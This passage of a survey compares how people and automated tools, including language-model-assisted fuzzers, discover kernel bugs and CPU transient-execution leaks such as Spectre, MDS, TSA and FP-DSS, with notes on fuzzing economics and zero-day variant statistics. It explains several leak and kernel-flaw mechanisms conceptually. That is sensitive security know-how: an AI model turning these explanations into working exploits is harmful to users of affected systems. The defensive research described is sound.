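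Yang and colleagues ran this on 141 drivers and network interfaces with missing descriptions. It produced valid descriptions for 127 of them, 42 after repair, in under five hours and for $34. Adding these to syzkaller's existing set increased the kernel code reached in a 24-hour run by only 2.3%, since people had already described much of the rest. On 28 drivers that mostly had hand-written descriptions, the model's versions reached 18% more code than the human ones. On ten network interfaces, they reached about 19% more code but triggered slightly fewer distinct crashes, so reaching more code doesn't always mean finding more bugs.

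The new descriptions led to 24 previously unknown bugs. One was in the device mapper, which took the size of a memory allocation from a field in the caller's data without checking it, a mistake very similar to the one in the chat server. A language model had written the description that led to this bug, but the bug was a variant of a long-known class.

SyzSpec generates descriptions without a language model. It uses *symbolic execution*, which analyses a function without fixed input values to work out the conditions an input must meet to follow each path through the code, and it turns those conditions into a description. In tests on 11 parts of the kernel, SyzSpec's descriptions reached about as much code as the hand-written ones, doing better on some parts and worse on others. Outside device drivers, however, Hao and colleagues still had to find the functions where the analysis should start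 and list them by hand.

*Symbolon* (2026) improves on SyzSpec with a learned method for rewriting the kernel code so that the analysis can recover more detail. Coverage rose on seven of ten targets, and distinct crashes rose from 12 to 18. A longer run found 21 kernel bugs that syzbot had not reported.

Most of the description may even be unnecessary. Bulekov, Das and colleagues (2023), in *No Grammar, No Problem*, built a fuzzer that needs little more than a list of files and system-call numbers. It supplies data when the kernel tries to read it, so nobody has to describe its layout in advance. On ten parts of the kernel that people had described extensively, it reached slightly more code than syzkaller on average, and it found nine new bugs. Five were in parts that syzkaller had been fuzzing for years. Its configuration files were less than 1.7% the size of the hand-written descriptions.

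Nogikh and Wang point out that deeply nested kernel code is hard to reach even with exact descriptions, because getting there can take a long series of correct steps. Some newer tools therefore use language models to write the sequences of calls too. SyzGPT generates seeds for system calls that syzkaller rarely uses properly. *KnitFuzz* (Zhang and Hoque, 2026) did something similar for network connections and reached up to 19% more code than earlier fuzzers, but found only two bugs, one of them new.

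AI systems also found more kernel flaws on their own in 2026, but in these fuzzing tools the model only helps the fuzzer reach code, and the existing oracles decide what counts as a failure. The resulting bugs are of familiar kinds. Yang and colleagues list uses of freed memory, memory leaks, deadlocks and a division by zero, among others, and Symbolon's 21 bugs look similar. These labels describe symptoms, though, so some of the bugs could still come from a new kind of mistake.

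Language models have started to choose between oracles as well. Syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), an August 2026 log from Google's service for testing proposed changes, records a model's assessment of a patch that let certain small programs inside the kernel open network connections. The model marked the patch as worth fuzzing and listed the main risks as errors in object lifetimes, reference counting and memory bounds. People had already built detectors for all of these errors, and the model rejected a separate run with KMSAN because KASAN and the standard detectors cover them.

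Writing new rules would be a bigger step. Bursey and colleagues suggested in 2024 that static analysis or a language model could add warnings to risky parts of the kernel, much as the developer did for the USB driver. They thought this might also expose kinds of bug that syzbot couldn't yet detect, such as type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. Even this would start from a class of bug that people had already named and described.

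## After Spectre, which CPU leaks did people find and which did tools find?

Processor leaks are a better test than kernel bugs of whether people find a new class before tools find its variants, because their discovery is recent enough to date. Researchers made this class of leak public in January 2018, and most tools that search finished processors for more examples appeared from 2020 onwards. The first of these tools found only variants. Since 2023, tools have also found leaks with previously undocumented causes, though people still had to work out those causes.

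### How discarded work leaks

When a processor runs `if (y < 10) z = array2[y]` and `y` has to come from slow memory, it doesn't wait for `y`. It predicts whether the condition will hold and, if it predicts yes, starts reading from the array. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result and the program continues as if the read had never happened. This discarded work is called *transient execution*. It leaves a trace because the read brought a piece of memory into the cache, a small, fast store, so later reads of that piece take measurably less time. An attacker who times such reads can learn which address the discarded read used, and so something about `y`.

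Spectre uses this effect to read secrets. The attacker first runs the check many times with valid values, which trains the processor's branch predictor to predict that the check will pass, and then supplies an index far outside the array. The processor transiently reads the value there and uses it to compute the address of a second read, which leaves a trace in the cache. Meltdown doesn't require a misprediction. A program tries to read kernel memory it isn't allowed to access, and the processor passes the value to the next few instructions before it blocks the access.

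### People reading manuals

In late April 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero began reading Intel's processor manuals. According to Fortune (2018), he only wanted to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. While reading, he began to look closely at how chips execute instructions ahead of time. On 1 June he reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM. Horn (2018) lists three variants. The first two became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown.

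Paul Kocher and four collaborators found Spectre independently of Horn, according to slides from Real World Crypto, a cryptography conference. Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Michael Schwarz in Graz also found Meltdown independently. *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw* (Busvine, 2018) reports that the three had thought the attack possible only in theory until Gruss read secrets out of his own machine. Gruss told Fortune that the other teams had clues about where to start, while Horn "was working from scratch".

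One source of inspiration was a blog post by Anders Fogh, another researcher, about his failed attempt to read kernel memory this way. He had the right idea but a mistake in his test program, according to *the microarchitectures that I saw and the ones that I hope to one day see*, a talk by someone who handled Horn's report at Intel. The speaker received the report the day it arrived, spent a couple of days reproducing and understanding it, and then flagged it as a "New Class of Issues". Recognizing the new class was a separate step, even with a working demonstration available. The speaker had also proposed that Intel search for such side channels itself. Management agreed, then changed its mind after a senior security expert said there would be no return on the investment.

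Once the class had been described, people could look for more examples on paper. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), by Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, sorted the known attacks into a tree. One main branch held attacks that follow a wrong prediction and the other held attacks that follow a fault, such as a forbidden read. Each branch was then divided by the type of predictor or fault. Some positions in the tree were empty because nobody had tried them. The researchers tried them and found six new attacks, two of the Meltdown type and four new ways to train a predictor for Spectre. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) similarly classified the timing channels that make a leak visible, listing potential channels beside the known ones. In both cases people carried out the third step, finding variants, with a classification instead of a fuzzer.

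The table lists some of the better-known leaks by year of publication. "Tool" means an automated search produced the first program to trigger the leak, and "both" means people also corrected the tool's assumptions between runs.

| Year | Leak | What it exposes or allows | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Spectre and Meltdown | memory that a program may not read | hand |
| 2018 | Foreshadow | cached data from memory marked as absent | hand |
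| 2019 | MDS (microarchitectural data sampling), including ZombieLoad | stale data in the chip's internal buffers | hand |
| 2020 | Medusa | stale data from the buffer for fast memory copies | tool (Transynther) |
| 2020 | LVI (load value injection) | an attacker feeds wrong data to a victim | hand |
| 2021 | FPVI (floating-point value injection) | a victim briefly works with a wrong arithmetic result | hand |
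| 2021 | Variable-latency Spectre | inputs of slow instructions | tool (Revizor) |
| 2023 | String comparison overrun and zero dividend injection | memory beyond a string; inputs of a division | tool (Revizor) |
| 2023 | Divider state sampling | the result of an earlier division | both (Revizor) |
| 2023 | Zenbleed | register contents | tool (a fuzzer) |
| 2023 | Downfall | stale data from vector registers | hand |
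| 2025 | TSA-L1 and TSA-SQ (transient scheduler attacks) | data of the kernel or another virtual machine | tool (Revizor) |
| 2026 | FP-DSS (floating-point divider state sampling) | stale data in the floating-point divider | tool (TREVEX) |

The later rows make tools look more dominant than they are, because the Revizor and TREVEX teams publish lists of what their tools find. *TREVEX* (Weber, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) still says that people discovered most transient execution attacks manually.

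### Mutating code that already leaks

By 2020 researchers had a collection of working attacks, and the simplest automated search was to vary them. Transynther does this for MDS, in which a faulting read picks up stale data from one of the processor's internal buffers. Many conditions can cause the fault, and testing them all by hand is slow. The tool mutates the code of ZombieLoad, Meltdown and two other attacks and mixes in random instructions (Schwarz, 2022, *CPU Fuzzing for Discovering Hardware-caused Information Leakage*). It also fills the buffers with known values beforehand, so that a leaked value can be traced to its buffer.

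In 26 hours Transynther found 100 distinct leakage patterns and reproduced seven known attacks. It also found one new vulnerability, Medusa, which Schwarz calls a variant of ZombieLoad. Medusa affects instructions that programs such as OpenSSL use to copy memory quickly, and the researchers used it to recover an RSA key from OpenSSL. Transynther also found a small mutation that brought back a supposedly fixed leak on Intel's Ice Lake chips. Intel then fixed the leak with an update to the *microcode*, the chip's internal firmware.

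SpeechMiner, also from 2020, combines building blocks from known attacks to measure how vulnerable a given processor is. Tools like these match the four-step sequence almost exactly, since people describe a leak and write an example, and the tool then generates variants of it. They are also poor evidence that tools *can't* find new classes, because their designers built them only to find variants.

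Schwarz rated the whole field "approximately as sophisticated as software fuzzing in 1990". Yet Osiris, another tool he worked on, needed no example of an attack. It generates one random instruction sequence to reset the processor's state, a second to change it and a third whose execution it times. If the timing depends on whether the second sequence ran, Osiris reports a side channel. In about four days per processor, it rediscovered two side channels and found four new ones. With one of them, a demonstration of Meltdown could read almost eight bytes at once, up from a maximum of three. These were new ways to observe a processor rather than new transient leaks, but Osiris found them by checking only whether the timing changed, regardless of the cause.

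### Comparing what may leak with what does

Revizor, a tool now developed at Microsoft, applies a similarly broad oracle to transient execution. It runs random programs, so it needs a rule to separate unexpected leaks, which count as failures, from the many expected ones that processors produce in normal operation. For example, someone who shares a cache with another program can learn roughly which addresses that program reads, and programmers who write cryptographic code already allow for this.

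People supply this rule as a *leakage model*, also called a contract. The basic model says that an attacker may learn the address of every memory access and the path a program takes, but only for instructions that the program really executes. Discarded work may reveal nothing more. For a program *p* and an input *i*, the model gives a *model trace*, Contract(*p*, *i*), which lists everything the attacker is allowed to learn. The chip gives a *hardware trace*, Measure(*p*, *i*, *μ*), which records the observable changes in the cache. The symbol *μ* stands for the processor's internal state, such as what its predictors have learned. The processor violates the model if, for some program and state, there are two inputs *i* and *i′* such that

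Contract(*p*, *i*) = Contract(*p*, *i′*) but Measure(*p*, *i*, *μ*) ≠ Measure(*p*, *i′*, *μ*).

Revizor searches for pairs of runs that should look the same to an attacker but look different. It never compares a model trace directly with a hardware trace, so nobody has to know how the chip works inside.

*Hide and Seek with Spectres* (Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a three-instruction program. The program compares the register `rax` with 10, jumps to the end if they differ, and otherwise reads memory at the address in `rbx`. The cache stores memory in 64-byte lines, so addresses 0 to 63 share line 0 and addresses 64 to 127 share line 1.

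| Input | `rax` | `rbx` | Model trace | Cache line affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | read from 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | read from 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | jump to end | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | jump to end | 1 |

On inputs 1 and 2, the program performs the read, which trains the branch predictor to expect it. On inputs 3 and 4, the program should skip the read, but the processor performs it transiently. Inputs 3 and 4 have the same model trace but affect different cache lines, so Revizor reports a violation. It has found the first variant of Spectre using a rule that doesn't refer to branches. The result also depends on chance. If `rbx` had been 30 in input 4, both reads would have fallen in line 0 and the test would not have revealed the leak.

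*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) used the model to filter out leaks the researchers had already found. They first tested an Intel Skylake chip against a strict model, and within minutes the tool found a violation, which turned out to be this first Spectre variant. They then changed the model to permit leaks from mispredicted branches and switched off the patch for another known variant, in which a read overtakes an earlier write to the same address. Revizor found that variant next. When they permitted both, it found a third leak, in which the time taken by a slow instruction shows up in the cache. This leak was new, but they called it a minor variant of Spectre. Other settings exposed MDS and a form of LVI. The tool found the known leaks in under two hours on average on an ordinary desktop computer, because each leak shows up in many programs and the search needs only one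 of them.

Revizor also disproved an assumption behind some proposed defences, that a write leaves the cache unchanged until the processor has confirmed it. It had no measure of coverage, because a commercial chip doesn't show which of its parts a program has exercised. Lenzen, Wu and colleagues (2025) have since tried to measure coverage with Fuzzilicon, a fuzzer that looks into the microcode of real x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's and AMD's.

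### 130 million tests in 16 hours

In 2023 Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues wrote that testing tools for commercial chips had detected every known class of speculative leak, but had not discovered "any fundamentally new kind". They blamed the limited scope of template-based tools and the slowness of model-based tools, where fewer than 0.5% of random tests had any chance of exposing a leak. Random tests rarely meet even one of the three requirements for a useful test: it triggers a wrong prediction, the discarded work leaves a visible trace, and two inputs share a model trace.

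The researchers added a step for each. The tool uses the chip's event counters to find and drop programs that discard no work. It then runs each remaining program again with a barrier after every instruction, which stops the processor from working ahead, and drops the program if the cache looks the same both times. Finally, it works out which parts of an input affect the model trace and randomises only the rest, so that pairs of inputs have equal model traces by design.

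The campaign tested 13 groups of instructions on each of four chips, with 100,000 programs per group and 100 inputs per program, or 130 million test cases per chip. It took 16 hours, while the earlier version of Revizor would have needed over two months. The campaign found two kinds of speculation that nobody had documented.

*String comparison overrun* affected all four chips, from both Intel and AMD. Some instructions compare two strings piece by piece until they find a match or reach a given count. If the count isn't ready, the processor keeps comparing past the end of the strings. How much memory it touches depends on whether and where it finds a match, so an attacker who controls one string can test guesses about the memory after the other. The researchers demonstrated this up to 22 bytes past the end, using two-byte comparisons that take at most 65,536 guesses each.

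*Zero dividend injection* affected only the Intel chips. A 64-bit division can divide a 128-bit number stored in two registers. If the upper half isn't ready, the processor provisionally treats it as zero. 2⁶⁴/4 and 2⁶³/2 both equal 2⁶², but the first then transiently gives 0, because the lower half of 2⁶⁴ is zero. An attacker can therefore tell the two divisions apart.

The researchers' account of the first discovery shows how they and Revizor divided the work. They chose the group of string instructions and told the tool to allow no speculative leaks. Unusually many programs passed the filters from the start, and after about three hours Revizor reported a violation. The researchers knew at once that it was new, because nobody had reported a speculative leak from that group. The violation came from a random program full of irrelevant instructions. Revizor's minimiser cut the program to 14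 instructions, and the researchers removed these one at a time until they found the one responsible. They then reverse-engineered the mechanism by hand.

So the tool triggered the failure, and people recognised it as new before they knew its cause. More speed did help. In a comparison on 500,000 programs per leak, ordinary random inputs exposed neither of the new leaks, while the improved inputs produced 11 violations from division and three from string comparison. The 2021 oracle could already have counted these failures, and unlike finding the nilfs bug in Linux, finding them did not require a new description.

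The researchers also avoided steering the search too closely. They didn't add a memory read after every instruction, which would have made discarded work easier to see, because the extra reads could have destroyed the conditions an unknown leak needed. Their tool still overlooked two known leaks whose instructions were all in the campaign, because running each program repeatedly didn't vary the state of the branch predictor enough. It couldn't find Meltdown or FPVI because the tests excluded the necessary faults or instructions.

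### Are these new classes?

Oleksenko and colleagues call the two discoveries new classes of leak. A critic could reply that both belong to a class people described in 2018, in which discarded work leaves a trace that depends on a secret. On that view, Revizor found two more variants, using an oracle that people had written for exactly this class. The argument is partly convincing, because the 2018 description was clearly good enough to build a detector from.

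But MDS and Foreshadow would also be variants by the same standard, so people would have found no new class of processor leak since 2018 either. If another mechanism that makes a processor work ahead on wrong data counts as a new class when people find it, it should also count as one when the tool finds it.

At that level, zero dividend injection has the better claim to being a new class. The researchers believed it was the first documented example of a commercial processor predicting a *value*, and nothing in the descriptions of Spectre or Meltdown would have led a competent person to test division. String comparison overrun is closer to the first Spectre variant, and a careful reader of the Spectre paper might have thought to test it. In both, the processor runs past a limit it hasn't yet checked, though the string version doesn't require training a predictor and fits in a single instruction.

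So far, neither leak has been nearly as important in practice as Spectre. The researchers counted 596 of the string instructions and 28 of the 64-bit divisions in one version of the Linux kernel, but did not establish whether any were exploitable.

### Testing what people believed about chips

In *Speculation at Fault*, Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues (2023) turned published claims about how processors handle errors, such as division by zero, into leakage models. Revizor then searched for violations of each model. After each violation, the researchers corrected the model by hand and ran the search again, until no more appeared. They tested four chip designs against five models, for 24 hours per combination of chip, model and type of error.

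This exposed three new leaks. The most consequential was divider state sampling on AMD's Zen+ chips, where a division by zero can transiently return a result that depends on an earlier division. AMD had said that its processors do not pass on data in this way. The discovery led to patches for Linux and other operating systems, according to *Revizor*, Microsoft's list of the tool's finds. The second leak was a new way to trigger MDS, which occurs when a program tries to modify read-only memory. In the third, data written to an invalid address could reach a later read from the valid version of that address. Both of these extend leaks that researchers had already described. The division leak is harder to classify, but people had at least stated the possibility beforehand, since AMD had denied it.

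### Leaks across isolation boundaries

Until then, Revizor had tested only code running in the kernel. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the boundaries that matter most for security: those between the kernel and a user's program, between two users' programs, between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and its host. People wrote a template for each type of crossing, with the exact instructions for switching sides, and the tool filled the gaps with random code. The templates describe how to cross a boundary, not how to attack it, so they resemble syzkaller's descriptions more than Transynther's examples.

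The tool tested whether the attacker's measurements revealed anything about the victim's data beyond the addresses the victim used and the path its code took. Switching between attacker and victim makes measurements noisy, so the tool repeated each suspicious measurement up to 320 times and reported a violation only if a statistical test still showed a difference.

The researchers tested six processors, three from Intel and three from AMD, for a total of 88 machine-days. They ran almost 30 million programs and made over 20 billion measurements. The tool found four new leaks and all six known types of leak that it could have found in these settings, with only two false positives. It also detected a mistake in a repair. Linux developers had nearly adopted a patch for divider state sampling that put the protective division in the wrong place, but human reviewers caught the mistake at the time.

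Two of the new leaks were serious. On an AMD Zen 4 chip, one virtual machine could read, one bit at a time, data that another had recently used. On the same chip, a user's program could recover data from roughly the last 32 writes, including writes by the kernel. AMD calls these leaks TSA-L1 and TSA-SQ and has issued fixes. The other two leaks let a user's program read protected control registers on AMD chips. They are clearly variants, because researchers already knew of such register reads on Intel chips, though AMD had said its chips were unaffected. AMD does not plan to fix these two leaks because it doesn't consider the exposed information sensitive.

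TSA is better evidence that a tool can find a new leak before people do. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on the kernel leak says that the search's designers didn't know of the vulnerability when they set it up, and that the search typically takes about five hours to find the leak. But they borrowed an idea from Meltdown by letting the random code attempt forbidden reads of kernel memory. These attempts helped expose the new leak, although it can occur without them.

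When Oleksenko and colleagues wrote their paper, they did not know the root cause of the leak between virtual machines and expected AMD to publish it. AMD, which had the chip's design, later explained that the cause was a "false completion", in which a read finishes with invalid data from the cache or from an earlier write. The symptom, stale data crossing a boundary, was familiar from MDS, but if a shared cause defines a class, the tool had triggered a new one.

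### TREVEX and the dispute over a variant

TREVEX, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, doesn't use a leakage model. According to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), it runs an attacker and a victim side by side on one processor core and has both execute the same or similar instructions. This fills the core's buffers with known data, so no one has to know which buffers matter. An operation with one correct result should leave a trace of only one value in the cache, and TREVEX reports any test that leaves traces of more than one value.

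Weber and colleagues used TREVEX to test 20 chip designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. Each chip ran for 25 hours and executed 140 million tests, according to SecWest. TREVEX found many known leaks again and was the first fuzzer to detect Downfall, according to CISPA's *Trevex*. People had published that leak in 2023, about three years before a fuzzer detected it.

Its main new find was FP-DSS, which leaks stale data from the floating-point divider of AMD's Zen and Zen+ chips. Even a malicious website could exploit it, though AMD considers the real-world risk limited. The researchers present it as a novel attack, but it looks like a variant of divider state sampling. Hofmann and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the integer divider on Zen+ chips could leak an earlier result, and testing the floating-point divider was an obvious next step. Revizor couldn't test it because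 it didn't yet support the floating-point instructions.

TREVEX also found a new way to trigger FPVI on AMD chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The original researchers had described FPVI in 2021 as a problem with *denormal* inputs, which are numbers so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format. TREVEX triggered it by multiplying two very small but non-denormal numbers whose product was too small to represent. Weber and colleagues reported this to AMD as a new issue. AMD replied that the 2021 vulnerability already covered it, because existing descriptions did not specifically require denormal inputs.

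AMD's reading is reasonable, and CISPA's own list calls the find a variant. But how broadly the leak is described affects who is protected. AMD's 2021 advice was to make the processor treat all such tiny numbers as zero, which also stops the new version. According to SecWest, some developers had instead built narrower defences around denormal inputs, and a defence that checks only the inputs does not stop the new version.

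## Why had automated search missed these flaws, and how many variants remain once a class is named?

A public description of a flaw doesn't guarantee that tools will find its variants, or even the flaw itself, as the long wait for a fuzzer to detect Downfall suggests. How much the description helps depends on why the tools were missing the flaw.

### Three ways to miss a flaw

An automated search can miss a flaw because nobody ran it on the faulty code, because it couldn't generate an input that triggers the flaw, or because it triggered the flaw but couldn't detect it. When a zero-day turns up, Stone recommends modifying fuzzers to learn why they hadn't found it.

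Shellshock escaped in all three ways, and Zalewski's harness, seed and check for new files each removed one of the obstacles.

| Why the search missed the flaw | Example | What a description of the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pointed it there | the nilfs leak, before syzkaller had a description of nilfs | the kind of place to look, though someone still has to list the places |
| It couldn't build the input | a Linux networking flaw that needed a flag missing from syzkaller's list | little, unless an example input comes with it |
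| It couldn't tell that the run had failed | uses of unset kernel memory, before KMSAN | a rule for the oracle, if someone can turn the description into a check |

Searching more code can find more bugs without any new class. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) compared a handwritten fuzz target with targets generated with the help of annotations and targets generated fully automatically. The automatic method found nearly ten times as many bugs as the annotated one and twenty times as many as the handwritten target. Most bugs appeared soon after a target started running, so the number of places tested mattered more than the time spent on each. The raw counts somewhat overstate the generated targets' results, since four of the 13 distinct bugs reported by the annotated method were false alarms.

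An oracle that can't see a failure is a more awkward problem, because the fuzzer's output gives no hint of it. Stone describes a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 tries to work out in advance what type of number a loop counter will hold. Its integer type includes plus and minus infinity, but adding the two gives "not a number", which doesn't belong to the type. This line is enough to trigger the flaw:

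`for (var i = -Infinity; i < 0; i += Infinity) { }`

V8 now relies on a false assumption about the counter, which an attacker can exploit with much more work. But the line causes no visible crash, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes could generate it and miss the flaw. Design flaws are even harder to find. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days exploited in 2025, explains that vendors struggle to detect such flaws because the software is behaving as designed.

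A description of the class helps most with the oracle, the check that decides whether a test has exposed a flaw, because it defines what to check for. It helps much less when the search can't produce the conditions that trigger the flaw, as with Meltdown in Oleksenko and colleagues' 2023 tests.

### The arithmetic of four characters

Bash's trigger, `() {`, is four characters long including the space. Four random bytes match it with a probability of 1 in 256⁴, so blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. That takes about 50 days at 1,000 tries a second, and about one search in 20 would still be running after 150 days.

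If coverage reveals each correct byte, as in libFuzzer's "HI!" example, the search needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, which take about a second. But if the program compares all four bytes in a single library call, coverage may be the same for one correct byte as for three, and the search again needs 4.3 billion tries.

Zalewski started with a seed that already contained the four characters, so they didn't have to be guessed. Even someone who knew only that environment variables usually hold ordinary text could have limited the guesses to the 95 printable ASCII characters. That leaves 95⁴, or about 81 million, combinations, which would take less than a day to try at the same speed.

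These figures cover only the first condition, since an attack also needs a complete function and a command after it. Still, 50 days on one machine is little computing time for a flaw this serious, which supports Zalewski's explanation that nobody had tried.

### What more machines buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what happens when more machines are added to a fuzzer that has a suitable target, harness and oracle but has stopped finding bugs. Using more than four CPU-years of runs by AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, they found that twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If the next bug requires twice the machines, the one after that requires four times as many, then eight times.

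Their explanation treats each test as a random draw. If bug *i* turns up in a test with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is the sum, over all bugs, of the chance that at least one test hits each:

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Suppose one bug turns up once in 1,000 tests on average, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. A million tests would then find about 11 bugs, and two million would find about 12. A billion tests, a thousand times the original effort, would find only about 21. With a thousand times the testing capacity, the owner could find the original 11 in a thousandth of the time.

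In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new for a month, then switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs in the next month. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer should find at most five more in a month.

The linear result follows almost directly from how Böhme and Falk calculated it. They took recorded runs and divided the times by the number of machines, assuming that machines share discoveries instantly, rather than running hundreds of machines together. They report that 512 machines would cut the time to expose a set of vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. Real machines lose time sharing what they find, so both results understate the computing needed in practice.

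The exponential result is more informative about software, because it holds only if a few bugs are easy to hit and a great many are very rare. It fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one remains. In the 25 test programs with known vulnerabilities, the number of vulnerabilities found rose in nearly a straight line with each doubling of machines, as predicted. Coverage did not always follow the prediction. For the XML library libxml2, it suddenly grew faster, and when the researchers extended the runs to three months, they found two separate straight-line phases. A search that seems to have levelled off can therefore speed up again.

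Both results also assume that the fuzzer stays the same. Böhme and Falk quote Cornelius Aschermann, who objected on Twitter that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, because better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. *FishFuzz* (2022), for example, used a new search strategy to find a flaw in less than a day in a program that earlier researchers had fuzzed for the equivalent of eight weeks. The strategy relied on existing sanitizers, and the 25 new bugs it found across 28 programs were of familiar types, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

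Describing a class can have the same effect on a narrower set of bugs. A good seed or a new rule raises *pᵢ* in the formula for variants of that class and leaves it about the same for other bugs. For the Bash flaws, the seed raised the chance of passing the first check from 1 in 4.3 billion to nearly 1. After such a change, a new curve begins, and the first machines added find more bugs per machine than later ones do.

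*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the same contrast with two numbers, the initial rate of discovery and how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. In the model, simple mutational fuzzing finds almost nothing after a few months, while the other three kinds of searcher still find flaws after ten years. One of the three is an AI that matches people on the second number and works ten times faster. These results are projections, but a new kind of searcher has since found many bugs in heavily tested code. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) counts 271 bugs that Anthropic's AI model Mythos identified for version 150 of Firefox, a browser that fuzzers were already testing by 2021.

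*Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of deciding how much extra conventional fuzzing to do in projects that run fuzzers continuously. The most efficient needed about 92 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, and others needed around 180.

### Estimating what a search has yet to find

A tester can use the results so far to estimate how likely the next test is to show something new. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of findings seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Statisticians also use it to judge how many animal species a survey has missed. Böhme and Falk's model comes from earlier work by Böhme that treats fuzzing as this kind of survey.

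Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 random messages to the chat server from the first section. One crash in the username code occurs 60 times, one in the attachment code occurs nine times, and three others occur once each. The rest of the messages cause no crash. Dividing the three crashes seen only once by the 10,000 messages gives an estimated chance of about 0.03% that the next message will cause a crash nobody has seen.

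This works because the next test is in nearly the same position as a test picked at random from the 10,000 already run. The picked test's result would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if its crash occurred just once. Exactly three tests fit that description, so the chance of picking one is 3 in 10,000, and the chance that the next test produces a new result is about the same.

The estimate gives the chance that the next test finds a new bug, not the number of bugs left. A chance of 0.03% could come from one bug that turns up in 0.03% of tests, or from 300 bugs that each turn up once in a million tests. The estimate also assumes that the chances stay fixed from test to test, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them each time it saves an input.

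A larger problem is that the estimate doesn't account for failures the oracle can't detect. Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,928 apparently harmless messages overstated their length and got back another user's data. The server didn't crash, so the fuzzer counted them as normal. The estimate would be 0.03% whether there were 2,000 leaks or none. If an engineer then added the rule that no receipt may be longer than its text, one of the most common failures in the run would appear at once, although the estimate had suggested that new findings would be rare.

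The same goes for code that the fuzzer never reaches. If the harness tests only the receipt function, a low estimate is no evidence that the code handling profile pictures is safe. The estimate measures how close one setup is to finding everything it can, and describing a new class usually leads people to change the setup.

### How often attackers find the variants

Project Zero's reviews of exploited zero-days give some idea of how many variants remain after people learn of a flaw. Google later moved the reviews to its Threat Analysis Group, and the latest one with a count of variants covers 2022.

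| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

The full-year figure comes from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Of the 17 variants, eight were related to zero-days that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021. In one case, a fuzzer had found the earlier flaw, a crash that Firefox's developers fixed in 2021, and attackers were exploiting a variant the next year.

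*We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 zero-days exploited in 2023, and Charrier and colleagues counted 90 for 2025. Neither reports how many were variants, so it is unclear whether the share kept rising after 2022. Google suggests that the rise from 2020 to 2022 may have occurred because defenders became better at spotting variants or at detecting attacks that use them, because attackers used more of them, or because fixes became less thorough.

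The counts also don't show how many variants a class has left. They start from exploited flaws and look back for an earlier related one, so each match shows only that at least one variant remained. They omit classes whose variants nobody exploited. Attackers probably also favour variants because they are easier to develop, which would inflate variants' share of exploited flaws.

Some variants took very little work. In a Windows component that handles printing for older programs, attackers exploited a flaw by sending message type 0x75. The variant exploited in 2020 used type 0x6D and slightly different positions in the message. Chrome's media code for Android had three related flaws in under a year. Outside researchers reported the first two, Guang Gong in August 2019 and Man Yue Mo in September. A third was still there seven months later, in April 2020, when someone reported that attackers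 were already using it. Stone called the second and third "essentially the same bug", reached by different routes.

Published research also leads many people to look for the same variants. Google reports more "bug collisions", in which several people find one flaw independently, and suggests that reading the same work gives them similar ideas. Such collisions can help defenders, because fixing a flaw that one person reports may also break an attacker's exploit.

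Defending one program against a whole class of flaw can stop attackers from using that class there. Uses of freed memory once made up half of Chrome's known exploitable bugs, and in 2022 Google announced MiraclePtr, a defence that makes them much harder to exploit. According to Stone and colleagues, 2023 was the first year on record in which none of the Chrome zero-days exploited, eight in all, was of this type. The class remained in other software, and Charrier and colleagues still list it among the main ways into browsers and operating-system kernels in 2025.

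### Fifty double fetches

A better measurement comes from a systematic search for one class of flaw, the *double fetch*, in one system. A double fetch occurs when the kernel reads the same value from a program's memory twice without checking whether it has changed. Suppose a program calls the kernel to copy some data and gives the length as 100 bytes. The kernel reads the length and sets aside 100 bytes. Before the kernel reads the length again to make the copy, another thread of the program changes the length to 5,000. The kernel then writes 4,900 bytes past the end of the space it set aside. The remedy is to copy the value into the kernel's own memory once and use only that copy.

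Fermin Serna's Microsoft post *MS08-061 the case of the kernel mode double fetch* explained a Windows flaw of this kind in October 2008. According to NCC Group's *Double Fetch Vulnerabilities in C and C++* (2022), it was the first to use the term "double fetch". People had usually described earlier flaws of this kind under older labels such as "buffer overflow". That label describes the damage and would lead a reader to check the buffer's size, which was correct when the kernel first read the length.

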